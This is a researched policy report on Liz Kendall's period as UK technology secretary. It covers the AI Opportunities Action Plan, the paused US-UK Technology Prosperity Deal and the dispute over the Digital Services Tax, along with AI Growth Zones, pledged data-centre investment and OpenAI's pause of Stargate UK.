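# Liz Kendall, the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal and Britain's AI growth agenda

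## Liz Kendall's appointment and the growth plan she inherited

Liz Kendall is a British Labour politician who was Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, in charge of government policy on artificial intelligence, from 5 September 2025 to 20 July 2026. She has been the MP for Leicester West since 2010 and had spent the previous fourteen months as work and pensions secretary. Thirteen days after her appointment, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to cooperate on AI, nuclear power and quantum technology. Critics say the pursuit of growth and of partnership with Washington weakened Britain's earlier ambitions on AI safety. Much of the growth agenda was already in place when Kendall took office.

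### The department and the AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023. Its official purpose, as quoted in Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*, was to speed up innovation and productivity through science, ensure that new technologies are developed and deployed safely, and modernise digital government. One minister was therefore responsible for both promoting AI and keeping it safe. DSIT also controlled £58.5 billion of the £86 billion that the government allotted to research and development over four years.

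DSIT included the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. AISI grew out of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its researchers give a model tasks, some of them dangerous in the wrong hands, and measure how far it gets. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told parliament that, in AISI's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. AISI also works with developers to strengthen a model's safeguards before release.

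All of this depends on the developers' consent. During Kendall's tenure, no British law required companies to hand over models for testing, and AISI could not block a release because of what it found.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, commissioned a plan for growth through AI as one of his first acts in office. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it, and DSIT published it on 13 January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, endorsed its 50 recommendations in the UK government's response.

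Clifford began with compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. He wanted a small publicly controlled stock, which ministers could direct to national priorities, a much larger privately owned stock on British soil, and access to more through agreements with friendly countries. He proposed expanding public compute through the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers open to researchers and start-ups, which would grow at least twentyfold by 2030. This implies spending roughly two and a half times as much, because he assumed that a pound spent on AI chips in 2030 would buy eight times as much computing as before. He also proposed AI Growth Zones, areas with quicker planning decisions and power supply, to attract private builders.

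He asked the government to open at least five valuable public datasets to AI developers through a planned National Data Library, and to offer data and computing time together to researchers and start-ups that settle in Britain. He wanted tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, though he conceded that nobody had a current estimate of the shortage and that the government needed to measure it first. He also wanted a headhunting team for elite researchers and a retraining system ready for workers whose jobs AI changes. Adoption would start in the public sector, where public bodies would look for uses, run quick pilots and spread the ones that worked, buying from young British companies where they could. "Sector champions" would draw up adoption plans with private industry.

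The plan was supposed to produce growth mostly through the use of AI. If firms and public services get more done with the same staff, output per worker rises, and Clifford wrote that adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. Britain would also gain from having its own leading AI companies, because it would keep some of the profits and have a say in how the technology develops. British companies need compute, data and trained people to build AI products, and other businesses need them to use those products.

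The numbers behind this are weak. The £400 billion comes from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First for Google, which sells AI. Clifford's claim that AI assistants save employees up to 20% of their time rests on interviews with business leaders. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, expects far less. Kendall told MPs that it put AI's contribution to productivity over its forecast period at 0.2%, not quite enough to reverse a 0.3% downgrade it had just made, while the International Monetary Fund thought 1.5% a year possible.

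Clifford also called investment in AI an "asymmetric bet", an argument that holds even if the £400 billion figure is wrong. He argued that if progress slows, Britain still benefits from today's systems and the infrastructure it has built, but if progress continues and Britain has no stake, other countries will make the decisions that matter. This is a reasonable case for investing something, but it gives little help in deciding how much to invest or what to give up for it.

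The plan also covered safety. Clifford recommended continued support for AISI and thought it "essential to act quickly" to make clear how frontier models would be regulated. He added that any such rules should preserve the trust and collaboration AISI had built up. Labour's promised AI bill might have provided that clarity, but Kendall left office without bringing it forward.

### Kendall's priorities

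On 3 December 2025, three months into the job, Kendall told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which scrutinised her department, "My No. 1 priority is growth" (*Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). Her second priority was reforming public services, and her third was making sure that people could take up the opportunities of AI. She said the third depended on keeping children safe online and giving workers the skills they need.

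"Safety" in that list means children's safety. The list omits the risks that AISI studies, although any minister naming three priorities will leave a lot out. When asked where her vision differed from Kyle's, Kendall said the two were "completely in alignment". She said the difference she brought was being a woman and a feminist, and one of her first acts had been to set up a taskforce to get more women into technology.

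She developed the growth argument on 28 January 2026, in her first speech on AI since her appointment. In *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (2026), she said Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on the number or size of its data centres, but could win the race to adopt AI. She argued that the countries that gained most from past general-purpose technologies, meaning inventions that change many industries at once, were those that spread them widest and deepest, not always those that invented them. Clifford's plan had cited a book on this subject, Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. But Clifford wanted Britain to lead in both building and using AI, with national champions at the frontier. Kendall kept public money for British AI companies but put adoption first.

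At Bloomberg, Kendall listed AISI's expertise among Britain's advantages, along with a "pragmatic approach on regulation" that spares business unnecessary red tape. She also said the country could set standards for how others use AI. As an example of standing up for safety, she cited her demand that Elon Musk's company X stop its chatbot Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of women and children.

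The speech set two targets. The first was to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 group of large advanced economies, but Kendall gave no date or measure for this. The second, which is easier to check, was to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030, up from the goal of 7.5 million that Starmer had set in 2025. That is almost a third of the workforce, and at least 2 million of them are to be in small and medium-sized businesses. Kendall reported in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026) that the government and its industry partners had delivered 1.7 million courses by April 2026. The number of courses is a generous measure of progress, because one person can take several and some are short introductions for beginners.

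Kendall was blunter than many ministers about employment. "Some jobs will go," she said at Bloomberg, and promised that the government would support people through the change. A new Future of Work Unit in DSIT would gather evidence on AI and the labour market and coordinate help across departments, with advice from a panel that included the main employers' body, the CBI, and the Trades Union Congress. In June she added £20 million for an alliance of businesses and unions to protect entry-level jobs. She also announced free AI bootcamps for school leavers with few qualifications, starting in the North West, with a guaranteed apprenticeship for those who finish. The support consisted of training, work placements and research, and she did not offer an income in either speech to people who lose their jobs to AI.

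Kendall inherited the plan from Clifford and Kyle, along with the twentyfold target for public compute and the idea of growth zones. Before she arrived, the spending review of June 2025 gave AISI £240 million, and the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol started up that July. Kendall began the Future of Work Unit, the women in tech taskforce and the early-careers alliance. She also set the G7 goal, raised the training target and, in June 2026, announced an adoption package of more than £200 million. Clifford recommended the Sovereign AI Unit, a government fund for British AI companies, and Kendall made it a standalone team. Her additions mostly concern workers and adoption, and none of them changed the terms on which the state deals with frontier AI developers.

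### The "three quarters" claim

At Bloomberg, Kendall also said that the government had delivered three quarters of the actions in the plan. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report subtitled *One Year On* and published the next day, lists 38 of 50 actions as delivered, or 76%. This is the government's own count, and the prime minister's data science team built the public dashboard that displays it, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*.

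Outside reviewers have checked parts of the count, and the results are weakest on regulation. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in its *AI report card* (2026), graded the overall result "a solid C", perhaps a B minus. It found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation and had done no work, for example, on reforming the rules for mining text and data to train AI. The regulatory news service MLex also concluded, in *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026), that ministers had completed only some of the regulatory tasks. Both are brief reviews of the government's own material rather than audits.

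A larger problem with the count is that several of Clifford's recommendations ask ministers to "explore", "consider" or "appoint" something, which a department can do without any effect on the economy. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, argues that dashboards track money allocated and programmes launched but not whether growth has changed. He also doubts that training will do much by itself. He thinks British firms hold back from AI because liability is unclear, regulation is ambiguous and the means of checking a system's safety are weak, so using it on a large scale looks reckless. Li offers no adoption figures to support this. If he is right, though, clearer rules would help growth, and a government that delayed regulation to promote growth would instead hold it back.

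Physical progress lagged behind the paperwork. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) reported that builders had begun preparing the ground at only one of the four growth zones then announced, and that data-centre developers routinely waited eight to ten years for a grid connection. The official investment figures also varied. Kendall said at Bloomberg that four zones would generate £100 billion of investment, but a day later the UK government credited five zones with £28.2 billion. The 76% figure is fair evidence that ministers were working through the list, but not that the plan was producing growth, which would have been early to expect after one year.

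### Departure

Kendall left the government on 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister and chose a new cabinet. By then she was putting more weight on national control of AI. In her parting statement, she said Britain needed "greater leverage and sovereign control" over the technology (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). She also named the ban on social media for under-16s, announced the month before, as a lasting achievement.

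Burnham abolished her department at the same time. Most of its work went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and other departments took over online safety and digital government. The official reason was that technology underlies every industry and public service and should not be treated as a separate sector, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026). The trade body techUK and the Startup Coalition had opposed the move in an open letter two days before Burnham took office, according to The Stack's *UK tech industry pleads don't do it to rumours of DSIT's demise* (2026). Narayan, who had been a junior minister in DSIT since the weekend of Kendall's appointment, became minister for AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that he is the first holder of that post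 to attend cabinet.

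## The Technology Prosperity Deal: its terms, its suspension and Kendall's part

Kendall inherited the Technology Prosperity Deal, much like the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Donald Trump and Keir Starmer signed it at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The US paused it less than three months later, and by late October 2026 it had only partly resumed.

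### The terms on AI

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* contains the deal's full text, which mostly lists subjects on which the two governments "intend to collaborate". These include AI, nuclear power, quantum technology, research security and 6G mobile networks.

The most concrete AI items concern research. American and British science agencies would run joint "flagship" programmes on AI for biotechnology, precision medicine and fusion energy, with some joint funding and time on public computing resources in both countries. NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop AI models for missions to the Moon and Mars. Some of this builds on older arrangements. The two countries' main public research funders agreed in 2023 to take joint proposals, as Lentini and Adam noted in *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), an analysis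 for the trade association BritishAmerican Business.

The governments also agreed to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", a phrase they did not define. The clause does not require either country to pass or repeal any laws. Lentini and Adam saw it as an opportunity for "a more lenient, innovation-focused AI policy" that still balanced the risks, and reported that some of their member companies feared British policy would stifle innovation.

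Another item promotes American and British exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". American companies lead in all three, so the item is worth more to the United States. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said of the whole deal that "the United States is exporting its world-class tech stack".

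Under the last AI item, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would advance their partnership "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They would work on standards and metrology (the science of measurement) for AI models, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. The White House summary lists the same three tasks but adds that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership, a phrase that is not in the memorandum. The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* promises deeper collaboration on "the science of AI security" and mentions "the safety of our citizens", although the word "safety" does not appear in the memorandum's AI clauses.

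The White House did not say what the partnership's earlier focus had been. In April 2024 the two bodies, both then called AI safety institutes, had agreed to jointly develop tests for advanced models. Both had dropped "safety" from their names by the time of the deal, so the change of emphasis was already under way. The memorandum allows for the testing work but gives priority to standards.

The text is not legally binding and commits neither government to spending money. The £31 billion cited in news reports was the total investment that companies pledged alongside the deal. Cooperation is supposed to take place within each country's existing laws, and Britain does not promise to drop or amend any of its own. The text does not mention the Digital Services Tax, the Online Safety Act or copyright. The White House said that the deal "commits the UK" to stop relying on Russian nuclear fuel by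 the end of 2028, which is an overstatement because this goal, like all the others, is only an aim. Unlike the nuclear clauses, the AI clauses have no dates.

### The link to the Economic Prosperity Deal

The deal was fragile because a sentence near the end of the memorandum made it operative "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the trade framework the two countries had reached on 8 May 2025. The framework set a basic American tariff of 10% on most British goods, cut the higher tariffs Trump had announced on British cars and aircraft parts, and opened both markets to more farm products. It left digital trade, economic security and product standards to later talks.

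The governments did not define "substantive progress" or say who would judge it. A government can formally leave the memorandum by giving written notice, a process that takes 180 days if the two sides cannot agree on a date. But a government that wants leverage can stop the cooperation without leaving, by holding that trade talks have not advanced far enough.

The same wording affects the timetable, because ministers were to set up a working group to oversee the deal within six months of it becoming operative. Lentini and Adam expected the group's first meeting by mid-March 2026 and the CBI expected it by April, but the six months do not begin unless the deal becomes operative.

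Duncan Edwards, who runs BritishAmerican Business, blamed vague drafting when he appeared before MPs on 10 February 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said the tariff half of the Economic Prosperity Deal was clear but the other half set out "big principles", which American negotiators thought allowed "a wholesale paradigm shift" in trade with Britain. The British side had red lines, but the published text did not include them. He thought the Technology Prosperity Deal had the same fault.

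### Who negotiated it, and what Kendall did

Most of the negotiating happened before Kendall arrived. The published terms of the Economic Prosperity Deal mentioned continuing talks on "a transformative technology partnership" in May 2025, four months before her appointment. Kyle, who became business secretary when Kendall replaced him, later said "We did [the U.S. deal] in three months", as Martuscelli reported in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (2026). If he was counting back from the signing, he ran DSIT for all but the last thirteen days of that period. His "we" does not identify the negotiators, and he had an interest in taking credit. Even so, Kendall had very little time to shape the terms.

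Kendall at first presented the deal, saying in the UK government press release of 16 September that it would bring "good jobs, life-saving treatments and faster medical breakthroughs". She also called it a vote of confidence in a British AI sector that had produced the chip designer Arm, the self-driving company Wayve and Google DeepMind. After the signing, she appeared with Kyle and Kratsios on a panel at Imperial College London (Johns, *Landmark tech deal celebrated as new era for UK-US science and innovation*).

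On 17 September, the day before the signing, Nick Robinson of BBC Radio 4 asked Kendall whether the government had given AI companies any guarantees on copyright. AI developers train their models on books, music and other protected work, and the government was still deciding what British law should allow. "No, we have not," she replied, according to The Bookseller's *The Publishers Association welcomes that copyright is off the table*, adding that the creative industries and AI companies both needed a solution that worked for them. The Publishers Association's chief executive, Dan Conway, took this to mean that copyright was "off the table". The memorandum supports Kendall's denial that the government had promised anything, but her answer left open what it would later decide.

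That day she also said that Britain remained committed to the Digital Services Tax, as Figueiredo and Hersey reported in *UK minister defends digital tax after Trump visit yields US tech investments* (2025).

After Trump and Starmer signed the deal, Kendall was responsible for carrying it out. The trade minister, Chris Bryant, told MPs on 9 March 2026 that it was "primarily a DSIT lead" (the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)), and her department also had responsibility for the working group. But Kendall did not control the trade talks the deal depended on. Kyle, the chief trade negotiator and Starmer's envoy Varun Chandra handled most of those, and the Treasury was responsible for the tax. Kendall's department was responsible for only one of the disputes that held up the deal, the one over online safety.

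### The suspension of December 2025

British officials confirmed on 16 December 2025 that the United States had paused the deal, Smout reported for Reuters in *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). The pause had begun the week before, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*, which drew on the Financial Times. One British official called it "hardball negotiating" and said, "We'll stand our ground." City AM reported that Kendall was in Washington with Kyle that same week for talks on steel, whisky tariffs and critical minerals. Smout mentioned only Kyle, who had asked three senior members of the Trump administration to keep up the momentum on the trade deal.

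The Americans had several complaints. British food rules keep out chlorine-washed chicken and hormone-treated beef, and ministers refused to change them. A less well-known dispute was over product standards. Britain mostly adopts standards from international bodies in which each country has one vote, while the United States relies heavily on private organisations that write standards for their industries. Scott Steedman of BSI, Britain's national standards body, told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain had agreed in May 2025 to discuss what counts as an "international standard". If the American private standards qualified, he said, British regulators could lose control over which standards they used, and trade with Europe would suffer. BSI's position depends on the present system.

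The Digital Services Tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with revenues above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from users in Britain, and it raises about £800 million a year, mostly from American firms. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had confirmed in her Budget a few weeks before the pause that she would keep the tax. The Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from harmful content, drew American objections on free-speech grounds.

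Accounts differ on which of these mattered most. The New York Times, which broke the story, named online safety, the tax and food, according to Smout. City AM listed food standards, industrial regulation and digital taxes, but not online safety. ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* added complaints about barriers in cars, pharmaceuticals and steel. Edwards gave MPs a more general reason, frustration at slow progress on the second half of the Economic Prosperity Deal.

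Kate Joseph, a senior trade official who had taken part in the talks, gave the Business and Trade Committee a different account. She said the tax had "not been a big feature" of the negotiations and that American trade officials had not been pushing the online safety issue. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said techUK had told him the tax was under discussion. Bryant said he had not seen any connection between the pause and the arguments over food and industrial goods. This is hard to reconcile with what Edwards said.

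Joseph's evidence is the most direct, but it covers only the trade talks, and she acknowledged that the Americans had raised the tax with other parts of the government. Most likely, officials in Washington resented both the tax and the Online Safety Act, while their trade negotiators spent most of their time on food and product standards. Of the suggested causes of the pause, online safety has the least evidence behind it.

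### Partial talks and a tariff threat

DSIT avoided the word "suspended". When an MP asked in January 2026 whether the deal had been suspended, Narayan replied in *Trade Agreements* (2026) that the department looked forward to "resuming work on this partnership as quickly as we can". The two governments reopened the civil nuclear part that month. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a February report in the Financial Times that talks on the deal had restarted but were stuck on the tax and online safety.

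The deal remained paused despite the talks. At the March hearing, Bryant said that "chunks" of it were going ahead and gave quantum research as an example. When Byrne replied that the committee had heard the quantum benchmarking work had stalled, Bryant cited a fusion project instead. The working group had not met and had no date set for a meeting. Two months later, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026), Bryant said the pause was still in place and the group would meet only when cooperation resumed in full.

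The government said throughout that Britain was committed to the deal. Kendall was by then talking more about Britain's dependence on foreign technology, but in April, at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, she said that AI sovereignty was "not about isolationism" (DIGIT's *Tech Secretary Calls for Decisive Move to Back British Tech*). Kyle was more enthusiastic. In June, when the working group had still not met, he told a conference in Brussels that the deal had led to £300 billion of commercial activity across the Atlantic, and proposed a similar one with the EU. His figure was twice the £150 billion of investment that ministers had announced during the state visit.

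In April, Trump threatened a "big tariff" on Britain over the Digital Services Tax, as Lacey recounted in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (2026) for the campaign group Tax Justice UK. At the end of June, he threatened a 100% tariff on any country that imposed such a tax on American technology companies, according to Ingham's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (2026).

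Burnham's new government had to respond. British diplomats had already assured Trump officials that Burnham would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In August the Trump administration said that the 100% threat was "not a bluff", and Britain signalled that it was willing to reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). But according to Kirkwood, Politico reported that Britain would replace the tax with "a global solution" once one existed, rather than simply scrap it. In a September letter to Burnham, published as Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), civil society groups asked him to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies.

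That month a new obstacle appeared when the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that Britain's alignment with EU rules was making it harder to expand the trade deal (Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026)). In November Britain and the EU agreed new deals on trade and youth movement, which are unlikely to have eased this objection (ABC News' *UK, EU agree deals on trade and youth movement, reshaping post-Brexit relationship* (2026)). Defence cooperation continued separately. In September the US and British defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, covering areas including critical infrastructure (Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026)).

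### Arguments for and against the deal

The trade body techUK supported the deal, arguing in *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) that it could give British researchers and start-ups access to more computing power and larger datasets than Britain could offer alone, and that shared standards would make it easier to sell in America. It also thought being "in lockstep with the US" would give British technology companies credibility and influence while countries compete to set the rules. Lentini and Adam also saw a safety benefit, because a formal link between AISI and CAISI would let British firms contribute to global AI safety frameworks.

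Most of the developers whose consent AISI needs are American, so good relations with Washington are useful to it. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes the wider expectation behind British policy that closeness to the United States will give Britain access to frontier technology and its AI governance institutions "a seat at the top table".

Both trade bodies represent companies that stood to gain from the deal, but both had reservations. techUK noted that nobody had settled which projects would go ahead, how much money they would get or who would lead them. Lentini and Adam regretted that the deal was unenforceable and mostly lacked targets and deadlines. They also wanted ministers to use a review of the Digital Services Tax to reconsider the tax's long-term role. Kendall had taken a different position on the radio. Steedman doubted that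 the deal was needed for standards. He told MPs that British and American experts were already working together on quantum standards, and that "We do not need any TPD to do that".

Critics feared that Britain would have to make concessions later. "We don't know what we have given away," said Nick Dearden of the campaign group Global Justice Now in September 2025, in remarks reported by Common Dreams. He expected American technology companies to press for weaker regulation and an end to the tax. Britain formally gave away nothing in the memorandum, but he was right that the companies would press for changes. Thirteen months later, Kirkwood asked whether Britain would trade away its power to regulate digital companies for closer ties with Washington, and what it would gain in return. By then, companies had abandoned some of the investment linked to the deal, and she saw signs that Burnham might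 make concessions to avoid tariffs.

So far Britain has conceded less than the critics feared. The tax was still in force in October 2026. While the deal was on hold, Starmer's government also announced a ban on social media for under-16s, which adds to the kind of online regulation that Washington dislikes. Britain became willing to discuss the tax after Trump threatened 100% tariffs on every country with such a tax, whether or not it had signed a technology deal. But the deal did give Washington more leverage, because Britain wanted the research programmes and the partnership between the two institutes, and the United States could withhold them without breaking any obligation.

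## Data centres, AI Growth Zones and the turn to British AI

Companies announced their £31 billion of investment on 16 September 2025, two days before Trump and Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal. The investment was not part of the memorandum, so the American suspension of the deal did not stop it. But by late 2026 two of the best-known projects were in trouble. OpenAI had paused Stargate UK, and Microsoft had left a planned supercomputer in Essex that cannot get grid power until the 2030s.

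### The £31 billion

The UK government put a sum on seven pledges:

| Company | Pledge | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22bn | AI infrastructure and running costs, 2025 to 2028 |
| Google | £5bn | Capital spending, research and engineering over two years, including Google DeepMind |
| CoreWeave | £1.5bn | Data-centre capacity and operations |
| Salesforce | £1.4bn | Its British business, including research teams, to 2030 |
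| AI Pathfinder | over £1bn | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £0.5bn | Data centres for businesses |
| Scale AI | £0.04bn | A larger London headquarters and more staff |

These add up to £31.4 billion, of which Microsoft's pledge is 70%. Only half of Microsoft's $30 billion was capital expenditure, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). The other half, about £11 billion, presumably goes mostly on running the company's British operations, which already employ 6,000 people. Microsoft would probably have spent much of that without a state visit.

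The government attributed the £31 billion to American firms, although AI Pathfinder is British. It gave no sum for Stargate UK or for Nvidia's promised investment in British start-ups. It also announced that Nvidia and its partners would install 120,000 advanced chips in Britain, up to half of them through Nscale, a British data-centre company. The £31 billion already covers at least some of these chips, because Microsoft's pledge included a supercomputer with more than 23,000 chips that Nscale would help to build.

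### How an AI Growth Zone works

Councils, devolved governments, data-centre developers and energy firms can all apply for a zone. The UK government's June 2025 guidance, *AI Growth Zones*, requires them to show that the site will have at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. They also need 100 acres of land, enough water, a credible route to planning permission by 2028 and letters of support from the local council. Officials warned applicants that the government's ability to speed up grid connections was "extremely limited", and that sites that depended on it were unlikely to succeed.

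Five months later, Kendall's department promised to speed up grid connections for the zones. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), which she presented to parliament on 13 November, called grid delays the biggest single obstacle to the zones. It proposed to give the zones priority for capacity that other projects release, and to let them reserve capacity at a particular connection point. The department would also explore letting developers build their own high-voltage lines. Officials estimated that the whole package could bring power to a site up to five years sooner, but much of it depended on a bill still before parliament and on changes to the grid's technical rules.

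Some zones also offer cheaper electricity. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more than the lines to the south can carry, and dealing with the surplus costs money. A data centre nearby can use that power, and the government proposed to pass on the saving as a discount from April 2027. It would be worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. A 500-megawatt data centre could save up to £80 million a year. The government offered no such discount in Oxfordshire or Wales, where three of the five zones are.

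Planning help applies mainly in England. The government said it would change national policy to favour data centres in the zones, spend £4.5 million on specialist planners to advise councils, and take over some decisions. English councils would keep all the growth in business rates from a zone for 25 years, which the government estimated would be worth £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. Every zone would also get up to £5 million to help local firms adopt AI.

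### The zones and their figures

The government named five zones before Kendall left office, four of them while she was technology secretary. Computer Weekly reported on the first, at the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and The Independent on the South Wales zone, which includes a former Ford engine plant.

| Zone | Announced | Technology secretary | Official plans |
|---|---|---|---|
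| Culham, Oxfordshire | January 2025 | Kyle | 100 megawatts at first, growing to 500 |
| North East (Blyth and Cobalt Park) | 16 September 2025 | Kendall | More than 5,000 jobs |
| North Wales | 13 November 2025 | Kendall | 3,450 jobs, perhaps with power from a small nuclear reactor at Wylfa |
| South Wales | November 2025 | Kendall | More than 5,000 jobs over ten years |
| Lanarkshire | 29 January 2026 | Kendall | 3,400 jobs and up to 500 megawatts of computing |

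Kendall's claim at Bloomberg that four zones would generate £100 billion appears to come from the November paper, where the figure was "up to" £100 billion of additional investment in the whole programme if the reforms worked. In a statement published by UK Parliament the same day as the paper, ministers said only that the measures had "the potential" to unlock that much. By January Kendall had dropped the qualification. On 18 March she told the Commons that five zones were unlocking £40 billion, according to Westminster Brief. Her two figures and the official total of £28.2 billion all appeared within seven weeks.

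Some of the underlying numbers were estimates rather than investment plans. The government had said the North East zone could attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants*, by the blogger EuropeanPowell (2026), reports that DSIT described this figure as its estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, in response to a freedom of information request from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. The later total of £28.2 billion for all five zones is too small to include both the £20 billion and the £10 billion that the investment firm Blackstone plans to spend in Northumberland, so ministers seem to have quietly dropped the £20 billion.

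The job figures are no firmer. DSIT acknowledged that its North East estimate came from the developer, and that it had reused the number for South Wales and scaled it down for Lanarkshire. The government commissioned an outside estimate only for North Wales. A minister said that 1,600 of the North East jobs would be direct, but 1,200 of those were in construction, leaving 400 permanent posts across ten data centres. EuropeanPowell advised Spotlight on Corruption on its research and opposes the zones, but these details come from the government's own answers.

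*Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, an assessment by the political monitoring firm Dods Political Intelligence after Burnham took office, found that the official figures mostly describe commitments and forecasts. In Lanarkshire, however, a £300 million financing package is paying for the expansion of one data centre and the construction of another, and South Wales had its first commercial commitment to take capacity. An August 2026 analysis of planning data found patchy activity across the zones. It is also unclear how much of this building the zones caused. EuropeanPowell noted that ten large data centres in the North East already had planning permission six months before the government created the zone there.

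Kendall's count of four zones was right, but the jobs and the £100 billion were projections. Relying on projections is normal for a one-year-old programme, since large data centres take years to build, but she was wrong to present the upper end of a forecast as the expected result.

### Local opposition

People near the proposed sites have objected to the data centres' demand for water and power, and to how the government chose the locations. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published in October 2026, found that 84% of ministers' meetings on data centres over two years were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met no environmental groups and only two community groups, both after deciding to put a zone in the group's area. Kendall met one of them, from Chapelhall in Lanarkshire, on the day she announced the zone. The government held no national consultation, unlike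 Germany, Canada and Ireland, which consulted the public on their data-centre strategies. Spotlight on Corruption wants a pause on new zones and new AI data centres until there are strict rules for them.

Applications needed the support of councils, but councils rarely dealt with senior people in DSIT. Five of the ten local authorities and devolved governments affected had no contact with its ministers or top officials before the announcement, apart from the formal application.

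Developers have also given the public poor information. In July 2026 Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) summarised a Guardian investigation that found the developer of a huge scheme in rural Scotland had misrepresented its plans for getting power. The journalist O'Malley (2026), who favours building more data centres, argues in *The Guardian's data centre reporting is needlessly hysterical* that some of the newspaper's claims about them are "not exactly wrong" but leave out important context.

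Burnham's government has responded to opposition to data centres without slowing their expansion. In October ministers were considering whether to make data-centre companies invest in nearby communities (Collins, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*, 2026). In November the growth minister, Dan Tomlinson, backed further expansion but said projects must bring local benefits and have the community's consent (International Business Times, *UK Minister Backs Data Center Expansion Despite Growing International Backlash*, 2026). If ministers apply it, consent would be a much stricter test than a letter from the council.

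### Stargate UK

Stargate UK was the British version of OpenAI's American data-centre programme. Nscale would run the data centres, Nvidia would supply the chips and OpenAI would use them. The companies planned for 8,000 chips at first and up to 31,000 later. The government expected some of the early chips to go to Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside that became part of the North East AI Growth Zone.

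OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that the pause came as OpenAI was reining in ambitious spending plans before an expected share listing.

The need to save money explains the timing better. British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, and the government had since offered a discount for data centres in the North East. OpenAI did not name the regulation it objected to. Energy may still explain why it chose to cut in Britain. In September George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now manages OpenAI's relations with national governments, said Canada had the energy and land for its data centres (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's head of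 countries says Canada has the energy and land*).

The plan may also have lacked substance from the start. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had apparently never been to a key site before the announcement. *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (凤凰网, 2026), a longer summary of the same Guardian investigation on a Chinese news site, reported that people familiar with the planning suggested this was because the government had hurriedly pressed Nscale and OpenAI into a partnership to have a major announcement for Trump's visit. Official records showed no meeting between either company and the local authority, although Nscale said its chief commercial officer had visited North Tyneside.

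These sources were anonymous, and people involved in a failed project have reasons to blame the government. But their account fits what the government published, which included a location and a chip count but no budget. In July, OpenAI answered questions about the site by repeating its April statement.

### Microsoft and the Loughton supercomputer

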